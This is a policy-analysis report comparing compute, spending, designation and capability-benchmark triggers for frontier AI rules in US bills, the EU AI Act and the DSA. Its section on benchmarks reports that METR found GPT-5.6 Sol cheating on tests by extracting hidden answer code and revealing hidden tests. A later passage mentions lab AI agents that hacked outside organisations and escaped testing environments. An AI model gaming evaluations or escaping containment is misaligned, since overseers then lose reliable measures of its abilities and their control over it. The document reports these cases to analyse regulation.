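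| Developer | Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI development spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | $4 billion | all duties | very large | covered |
| Birch | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | $1.5 billion | lighter duties | large | covered |
| Cedar | 5 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $5 billion | none | none | covered |
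| Dogwood | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million | $200 million | none | none | not covered |
| Elm | 3 × 10^26 | none | $1.5 billion | lighter duties | lowest tier | covered |

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger, which doesn't use compute, gives the same results as Anthropic's framework for all five. A run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so almost any company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI will have done a run that large. The compute threshold mostly excludes companies that spend heavily on other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. Anthropic's proposal therefore works almost like an entity-based trigger.

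Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the framework has only one tier. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $100 million and spent $700 million a year would have no duties under it, although both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would require at least incident reports. But Anthropic's requirements extend to more of a covered company's models. The company's risk reports, due at least every six months, would have to discuss all the models it offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. They would cover a smaller successor to a larger model, as GPT-5 may have been.

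A government agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and the framework doesn't limit it to raising them. Anthropic also expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers might then add a capability threshold.

#### Sacks's objection

Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published a leaked copy on October 16, 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump had earlier appointed as his AI adviser, objected to the bill's 10^25 threshold. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

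Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. The largest training run with a firm public estimate used about 50 times as many. If compute were the only test, the rules would cover start-ups that could spend $14 million on a training run, and more of them each year as chips got cheaper.

His objection is much weaker if the draft kept the framework's conditions on revenue and spending, because a company with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending is not a small start-up. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes those conditions as part of the framework but doesn't say whether the bill includes them. Even with those conditions, "eventually" is a reasonable worry. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation, not with the growth of the AI industry, so established software companies that sell AI products and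 train one fairly large model could come under the law over time. The annual review could correct this if the agency used it to raise the threshold.

Critics on the safety side mostly objected to parts of the draft other than which developers it would cover. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, they considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it set no standards for independent evaluators and made a dangerous model harder to block. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, to four criticisms: the override of state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the company had learned enough from that summer's safety incidents.

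#### Status of the bills

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September 2026. By mid-October Congress had passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the November midterm elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that would override state laws. On November 5, Baker Botts still described the draft as early, private and one of several competing proposals.

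The Senate may take a different approach. Semafor reported on September 10 that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were working on a bill with Majority Leader John Thune, and that people following the talks saw it as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators hadn't released the text, so it wasn't clear whether the bill would count spending. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

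### Why spending falls less than training compute

When developers find a better use for computation than a bigger final training run, they usually spend the money on that instead of saving it. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on AI development. In the first year, it trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which costs $417 million at $2 per chip-hour. The rest of the budget pays for experiments, data and staff. In the second year, its researchers get better results from a smaller model with more reinforcement learning, using 9 × 10^25 operations in total at a cost of $125 million.

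Training compute has fallen by 70%, and the new model is below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer spends the $292 million it saved on more experiments, its development spending doesn't change. Even if it keeps the money, its spending falls by only about 10%, because the final run was 14% of the budget. In general, the percentage fall in spending is at most the run's share of the budget times the percentage cut in the run's cost.

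The final training run seems to account for a small share of development spending at some leading companies. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which suggests this, although the finding covers one company and only compute. Reinforcement learning also involves costs that add few or no operations to the training total. For example, a company may pay software engineers or biologists to write realistic tasks and other experts to check the answers. A spending test counts these payments, which a compute threshold misses.

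Spending would be a less reliable trigger if developers moved money from research to running their models. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on development, security and evaluation, but not the cost of answering customers' questions. A developer could make an existing model much more useful by letting it reason for longer, and most of the extra cost would be for operations. Spending would also be a poor guide to the capabilities of a rival that copied a leading model cheaply. If Magic's claim to have matched a much larger model with a fiftieth of the compute is true, a company could come close to the frontier on a budget far below $1 billion.

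Spending is steady, but how much that helps depends on how a law combines it with compute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that has once trained a model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer, so training a smaller model next wouldn't remove it from the large tier. But the company's safety framework would only have to cover its models above the threshold. A new competitor that spent $10 billion on reinforcement learning without ever exceeding 10^26 operations would have no duties under the Act. Anthropic's lower compute threshold makes this gap much smaller, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger doesn't have it.

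### How hard is spending to audit?

Adding up everything a company spent is far easier than deciding how much of it went to AI development. Four kinds of cost cause most of the difficulty.

The same chips can train a model at night and serve customers during the day, so someone has to divide their cost between the two uses. It also matters when the cost counts. Suppose a company buys $2 billion worth of chips and uses them for development 60% of the time. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred" regardless of accounting treatment, which seems to mean that $1.2 billion counts at once and the company passes $1 billion immediately. Ball's draft relies on standard accounting rules, under which a company would normally spread the price over the chips' useful life. If that is four years, $300 million counts each year, for a total of $900 million after three years. A drawback of the FRONTIER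 Act's method is that the purchase drops out of the total after 36 months even if the chips are still running.

Cloud companies sometimes invest in AI laboratories partly by giving them credits for free or discounted computing. If a laboratory uses $800 million worth of computing but pays only $200 million in cash, either amount could count as its development spending. SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act specified market prices for training compute, but the bill doesn't. The word "incurred" might cover the credits, though a company near the threshold would have reason to argue that it doesn't.

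Salaries are hard to divide because many researchers work on both new models and existing products. A company can ask them to record their hours or estimate the split, but an estimate is hard for an outsider to check. The bill also doesn't mention company shares given to staff, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay. Companies have dealt with similar questions about wages and rented computers for decades under the US research tax credit, though the tax authorities often dispute their answers.

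The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' spending but doesn't define control. Read literally, its definition of an affiliate covers only companies connected "through an intermediary", which would leave out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it could matter if the parent bought the chips and the laboratory only used them. Ball's draft is clearer because it treats anyone with at least 25% of a company's voting interests as having control, so a large investor's spending on AI research could count toward the laboratory's total.

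The FRONTIER Act's annual audit checks only whether a large developer has followed its safety framework. A company that calculates its spending at $950 million is below the threshold and doesn't need an auditor. According to the Canary Institute, the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to demand documents. The department could compare a company's claims with its chip purchases or fundraising, and the Attorney General could sue, but neither would receive regular spending figures from a company that said it was below the threshold.

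Ball's draft would require a company to publish its safety framework within 120 days after its audited financial statements first recognised enough spending to meet the threshold. This brings in an independent accountant, but financial statements normally give one total for research and development, with no separate figure for frontier AI. The auditor would have to produce that figure under rules the accounting profession hasn't yet written.

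These problems matter most for companies close to a threshold. A developer that spends $15 billion a year on AI will exceed $1 billion under any reasonable method, and a start-up that has raised only $300 million probably won't. For companies in between, a regulator could reduce disputes by requiring anyone with a model above the compute threshold to report its total spending every year and how it divided shared costs.

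## How can the European Commission designate a model?

The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold, but the European Commission can decide that the strictest duties also apply to a particular model below it. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act gives a regulator this power. The American tests use figures that a company calculates about itself, and a company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations has no duties, however capable those models are.

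### Two conditions, either of which is enough

The classification rule is in Article 51 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as of July 27, 2026, under which a general-purpose AI model is a systemic-risk model if it meets "any of the following conditions":

- It has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and methods, including benchmarks.
- The Commission has decided that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that, with regard to the criteria in Annex XIII.

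A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet the capability condition. So the legal test is capability even for a model far above the threshold, and compute mainly determines who bears the burden of proof.

This wording also affects smaller models. The distilled model in the earlier example comes to 9 × 10^24 operations under the Commission's counting rules. If it matched the best models in the world, it would meet the capability condition without any decision by the Commission, and its provider would have to notify the Commission as if the model had crossed the threshold. But the provider would first have to judge whether it did match them, and Article 51 names no benchmark or score. The article requires the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators as technology develops, but the July 2026 text lists none. A provider could easily conclude in good faith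 that its model was slightly behind. Below 10^25 operations, the rules therefore depend mostly on the Commission designating models.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It would do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, whereas under the FRONTIER Act only Congress could lower it. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, though they support changes in opposite directions. As of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

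### Notification and the provider's chance to rebut

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that its model will meet it. For example, a developer that decides on March 1 to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations knows that day that the model will cross the threshold, so it should notify the Commission by March 15, even if training lasts until the summer.

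The notification must include the estimated compute and the method of calculating it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The provider may accompany its notification with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them, and the model counts as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

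The article gives no example of an argument that would succeed. A provider might argue that its model took a lot of compute for reasons unrelated to general capability. A video generator could be such a model, since models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute. A provider might also argue that its general model is no longer among the most capable. Dogwood, the imaginary start-up whose model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, could point out that the largest training runs now use many times more. An argument about safeguards, such as careful customer screening, looks less promising, because screening isn't a characteristic of the model.

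The word "exceptionally" will become harder to justify as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations was already long in mid-2025, and many later models above that threshold will be well behind the frontier at release. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, it will have to either accept arguments for exemption routinely or apply the strictest duties to many ordinary models.

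### Designation and the scientific panel

The Commission may designate a model if it learns that the model poses systemic risks and the provider hasn't notified the Commission. It may also designate any general-purpose model under Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on enforcement.

Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send an alert to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Article 51 mentions qualified alerts without saying which kind, while Article 52 refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. It is unclear, then, whether an alert that a small model had caught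 up with the frontier could lead directly to designation. The ambiguity probably matters little, because the Commission could still act on its own initiative after receiving such an alert.

An alert lets experts outside the Commission put a model on its agenda, which helps if the AI Office has missed the model or finds it politically awkward. The Commission doesn't have to designate the model in response. No US law described so far has a similar channel for a model below the compute threshold.

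A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only six months or more after the decision and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. The Commission "may" then reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

Read literally, this right covers only models designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model crossed 10^25 operations, and whose arguments the Commission rejected, has no explicit right to argue two years later that the model is now far behind newer models. It would have to hope that the Commission raised the threshold. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but it may leave out trade secrets and other confidential information.

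### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Council of the EU (2024) text of the Act lists seven criteria. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Criterion in Annex XIII |
|---|---|
| Size | (a) number of parameters |
| Size | (b) quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) |
| Size | (c) training compute, measured directly or through estimated training cost, time or energy use |
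| Capability | (d) types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each |
| Capability | (e) benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use |
| Reach | (f) high impact on the EU's internal market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
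| Reach | (g) number of registered end users |

The grouping is a little rough, because the quality of a data set is also evidence of capability. Training cost appears here too, as it did in SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act, but only as one way of estimating compute. A low training cost doesn't exempt a model. The list doesn't include the company's revenue or total spending.

The annex doesn't weight the criteria or require a model to meet a minimum number of them. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the decision as an "overall assessment", so a model with few parameters and a modest data set could qualify if its evaluation results were strong enough. The Commission can also amend the annex by delegated act.

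The capability group would matter most for a model that gets its performance from reinforcement learning, distillation or long reasoning. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designation. The comment is about AI agents, which take actions such as running programs or sending requests to other software, and the Commission calls its views on them preliminary. It still suggests that a model could qualify because of what it can do with tools, even if its training run was unremarkable. It is unclear how reliably anyone can measure such abilities.

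Recital 111 also notes that a model's full range of capabilities may become known only after its release or once other companies build on it. Designation can take account of this later evidence, unlike a threshold calculated before training.

### Ten thousand business users

Criterion (f) contains the annex's only numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That is about one in 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million businesses.

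The presumption at 10,000 business users is weaker than the one at 10^25 operations. A model that crosses the compute threshold has systemic-risk status unless the provider rebuts the presumption, and the provider must notify the Commission. Reaching 10,000 business users establishes only one of the seven criteria for designation. The provider doesn't have to notify anyone, and the model's status doesn't change unless the Commission designates it.

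Suppose a company called Fern trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and sells it to 12,000 European firms, which use it to sort invoices and answer customers' emails. The Act presumes that Fern's model has a high market impact. It is unclear whether that alone would be enough for designation. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and Recital 111 treats significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high capability. But the same recital begins by stating that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a popular but mediocre model, its provider would have reasonable grounds to challenge the decision in court.

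Registered business users are also hard to count. The annex doesn't define the term. The phrase "made available" suggests that a firm counts once it has access, even if it never uses the model. Many firms reach a model through a cloud company or inside someone else's software, so the model's provider may not know who they are. The provider of an open model may have no registered users, although thousands of firms could be running their own copies. The criterion therefore works best for models sold directly through accounts.

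Under criterion (g), the Commission considers the number of end users, the people who use the model themselves. The criterion sets no threshold and creates no presumption, so the Commission can treat 100 million end users as strong evidence or as background. One advantage is that a provider can't keep its count just below a threshold.

How much a model's reach should count depends on the danger. If a widely used model has a hidden flaw, thousands of companies may suffer from it at once, and a model that manipulates people does more harm the more people use it. But the number of users is a poor guide to whether one person could use a model to help make a biological weapon.

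### Why this differs from the American size tests

The revenue and spending tests in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply in addition to other conditions, so they can only reduce the number of developers with the heavier duties. By contrast, under Annex XIII a small company, a cheap training run or a lack of revenue doesn't exempt a model, and the Commission's decision can only add models to those that already qualify by their capabilities.

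The imaginary developers from the previous section show the difference. Suppose that Fern has $30 million in revenue and that all six offer their models in the EU:

| Developer | Largest model | Yearly revenue | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | all duties | presumed systemic-risk |
| Birch | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | lighter duties | presumed systemic-risk |
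| Cedar | 5 × 10^25 | $20 billion | none | presumed systemic-risk |
| Dogwood | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million | none | presumed systemic-risk |
| Elm | 3 × 10^26 | none | lighter duties | presumed systemic-risk |
| Fern | 9 × 10^24 | $30 million | none | only if the model matches the frontier or the Commission designates it |

Most of the extra coverage in this table comes from the lower compute threshold. Designation matters only for Fern. The Commission would have little reason to designate Fern's model if it only sorted invoices. But if Fern had distilled it from one of the world's best models and it performed almost as well, the Commission could designate it. California would have to change its law to cover such a model.

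The EU's approach also places a burden on Dogwood, a start-up that has to notify the Commission and argue its case even though its model is far behind the frontier. An American-style revenue test would spare it this work.

### What the discretion costs

The Commission has a lot of discretion over designation. Under Article 52 it "may" designate a model but doesn't have to, even when the case is strong, so two similar models could end up with different duties. Outside pressure could also affect its decisions. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* reports that Washington accuses the EU of unfairly targeting American technology companies. An official who designates an American model based on an overall assessment is more open to this accusation than one who applies a numerical threshold, and may prefer to wait.

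The Commission's discretion makes the Act harder to game. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations avoids the presumption, but the Commission could still designate its model. Under SB 53, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations is not covered.

Developers of models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations cannot calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate their models. The California Report, by contrast, recommended triggers that a company can apply before it starts training. Few developers need to worry, because the standard of equivalence to the most advanced models is high. The exceptions are small laboratories with unusually efficient methods and companies that distil strong models. The Commission could help them by publishing how it weighs the criteria, or by adding the benchmarks that Article 51 allows for.

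The timing of designation adds to the uncertainty. Once the Commission designates a model, its provider must evaluate it, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A provider that still controls the model can do most of this after release. But if it has already published the weights, it can't add safeguards to other people's copies and has no reason to protect the weights from theft, so the designation mostly affects the next version.

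#### Who has the evidence

The Commission has to justify designating a model below the compute threshold, and the provider has most of the evidence. If a model is above the threshold, its provider has to show that it is an exception.

Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare and the AI Office can request. For every general-purpose model, this includes the number of parameters, the types of input and output, information about the training data, the compute used and the energy consumed. The list covers the size criteria in Annex XIII quite well but leaves out the number of business or end users. It requires detailed evaluation results only for models that already have systemic-risk status. These results would be the most useful evidence for designating a small, highly capable model, but the provider doesn't have to document them until the Commission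 has designated the model. The Commission can easily get the size data, which matters least in such a case.

The Commission may also have less documentation to work from when a model is open. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), some open-source models are exempt from documentation duties under certain conditions, unless they are systemic-risk models. But the Commission can test a published model itself, which may give it better evidence than the provider's own results.

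The Commission can also ask companies for information and evaluate closed models, but this takes time, and the standard changes in the meantime because it depends on what the most advanced models can do. If the Commission needed a year to prove that a model matched the frontier at its release, the frontier would have advanced by the time of the decision, and the provider could argue that the model no longer qualified, even though it was as dangerous as before. A relative standard suits a law meant to monitor the leading models closely, but it works poorly for capabilities that stay dangerous after they become common.

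### How the Commission has used its powers

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could only begin enforcing them, including with fines, on August 2, 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The later deadline covers Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, which are among the largest models with a public compute estimate.

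The scientific panel had 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Companies that build on other firms' models can report suspected violations by the providers, and may be useful sources because they often know what a model can do in practice.

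As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced that it has designated any model under the AI Act. One reason may be that the best-known models from the leading companies were probably trained with more than 10^25 operations, so the presumption already covers them. Efficient models below the threshold, such as the one Magic says it built with about a fiftieth of a rival's compute, would test the power to designate, and the Commission would bear the burden of proof for them.

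In late August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. By October 11 it was reviewing the replies, Arab48 reports. It didn't name the companies, and a request isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so some of the recipients are probably well behind the frontier. Their replies could show the Commission whether any of them has a model worth designating.

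The first serious dispute may be about unreleased models. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the EU has the tools it needs.

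The Act can be read either way on whether it covers models that are never released. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 also exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission can't settle the question by designating such a model, because it can designate only general-purpose AI models. If the narrower reading is right, a laboratory like Elm that never released its model would escape the EU's rules as well as most of California's.

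### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines and is separate from the AI Act. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026).

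Under the DSA, a platform or search engine qualifies for the stricter rules if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million such users in the six months to March 31, 2026, more than three times the threshold. The Commission designated the forum Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox on the same day. Roblox had estimated its average at 46.6 million, about 4% above the threshold.

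The harder question was whether a chatbot is a search engine. OpenAI's figure had already reached 120.4 million in October 2025, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed then that officials were looking into it. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that the DSA should be read functionally, so that a service that writes answers from web pages can be a search engine, just like one that lists links. The Commission reached the same result, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' questions, including by searching the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026).

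The decision came about ten months after that disclosure, although nobody doubted that ChatGPT had enough users. If a provider disputed how capable its model was, the Commission would probably need at least as long to designate the model under Annex XIII.

| | AI Act presumption | AI Act designation | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test examines | a model | a model | an online platform or search engine |
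| Decisive figure | more than 10^25 training operations | none | 45 million average monthly users in the EU |
| Who acts first | the provider, by notifying | the Commission, alone or after an alert | the service, by reporting its users |
| Way out | arguments submitted with the notification | reassessment after six months at the earliest | possible after a full year below 45 million |

ChatGPT's new duties also concern different dangers from the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models. The three services have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). They have to assess and reduce risks from their services and algorithms, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections and users' well-being. They also need an independent audit every year, and fines can reach 6%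 of global annual revenue. The number of users is a sensible trigger for these duties because the harm grows with the audience. The AI Act's duties mainly concern help with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over the model, and a model with very few users can pose some of these dangers.

Services and models also don't match one to one. A chatbot can run on several models and send easy questions to a small one, so the Commission can't simply count the 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search feature as users of any particular model under Annex XIII. One model may also run inside thousands of products that each have too few users for the DSA but together bring the model well past 10,000 business users. If OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, the DSA designation stays in place, but under the AI Act the new model has to qualify by its own capabilities or by a new decision.

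## Can measured capability serve as a trigger?

A developer whose model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train must judge for itself whether the EU's capability condition applies, because the AI Act names no test to settle this. The dangers described in US laws are mostly capabilities, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, yet no US law or bill discussed so far covers a model because of a test result. The first version of SB 1047 included a condition on similar benchmark performance, but the bill's author replaced it.

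Some older laws rely on laboratory results. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. The limit works because chemists agree on how to measure lead, and a toy contains the same amount in the laboratory as at home. Tests of AI models give less stable results, and those results come late.

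### Timing and cost

Nobody can test a model before training has produced one. Heim and Koessler considered using capability forecasts instead but thought them unreliable because the forecasters disagreed so much. Duties that matter during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, therefore can't depend on a test of the finished model.

A law could solve part of this problem by attaching the duties to the company. Once one of its models triggered them, the company would have to protect its next model from the first day of training. Developers could also test partly trained models. But a new developer's first dangerous model would not be covered until someone tested it.

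The cost of measuring capability depends on the kind of test. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) presents six benchmarks designed for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Its rule of thumb is to reject any benchmark that costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks at those limits would cost $6,000 and take 18 days of work, while a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

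Most models wouldn't need all six tests. The developer would start with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge that most developers run anyway, and could stop if the model scored below 65%. Otherwise, the model would answer harder science and mathematics questions, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed would take the expensive tests, in which they write and run software.

Tests for specific dangers cost more than tests of general ability, because cybersecurity specialists or biologists must design them and often take part. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, calls their cost a significant practical barrier. The tests closest to the purpose of the laws are therefore too expensive to require of every developer, and the affordable tests measure general ability.

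### One model, three results

The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

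| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | no |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | yes |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given | yes |

Suppose a law covered models with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be outside the law under METR's standard method and inside it under the other two. Even under the standard method, 24 hours lies within the interval, so the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. Neither the regulator nor the developer could prove which side of the threshold the model was on, because its true horizon might be 5 hours or 40.

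Legislators could specify how to score cheating, but each method has a drawback. Counting it as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR excluded cheating attempts and had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. And if a law is about hacking, skill at exploiting the testing software is itself a reason for concern.

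The estimates were already imprecise before cheating became such a problem. METR estimated the time horizon of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, almost a fivefold difference. That is precise enough to follow a trend over several years, but it would give a court little basis for deciding whether a model near the threshold had crossed it.

METR considered none of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, but it still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research. This kind of judgement can inform a decision by an official with discretion, such as one applying Annex XIII of the AI Act, but it can't trigger a statute that relies on a fixed number.

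### How fast benchmarks wear out

A capability threshold also needs a test that stays informative for as long as the law is in force. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, became a standard measure after OpenAI published it in August 2024. About 18 months later, in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks or their solutions had got into the models' training data.

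The Chinese edition of the post, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that solved everything correctly without having seen the answers might score only about 84%. The slowdown was therefore partly due to faulty tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

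OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. In July it audited that test too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

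Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to NeuronFeed's account of the audit. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some faulty tests therefore probably accept wrong or incomplete solutions, while others reject good ones. A legal threshold of 50% would have covered no model at the start and at least the best one by the end, and nobody could have told how much of the rise reflected better coding ability.

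Many researchers had studied these public tests closely, so tests that fewer people have examined may have just as many faults. Keeping the questions secret would reduce contamination, but it would also prevent developers from checking their models in advance and outsiders from looking for mistakes.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum, and would update the whole set of benchmarks every six months. They would let the regulator lower the maximum to account for faulty tasks. Without that adjustment, no model could score close enough to 100% on SWE-bench Verified to retire it, except by cheating. An expert group could keep to this schedule, but a state legislature probably couldn't.

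### A capability score for the EU

Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose a way to combine several benchmark results into one number, which the Commission could use to apply the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. They take many models' scores on the same benchmarks and put each benchmark on a common scale. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, and treat that combination as a measure of general capability.

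The worked example uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

A model's score is the weighted sum of its results on four benchmarks, each written as a fraction, minus 5.25. The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

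OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, for a combined score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model with a combined score at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities.

| Model | Score | With GPT-4o as reference (0.99) | With o1-preview as reference (2.79) | Above 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 3.11 | covered | covered | no public figure |
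| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | covered | not covered | no |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 0.52 | not covered | not covered | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.66 | not covered | not covered | probably not |

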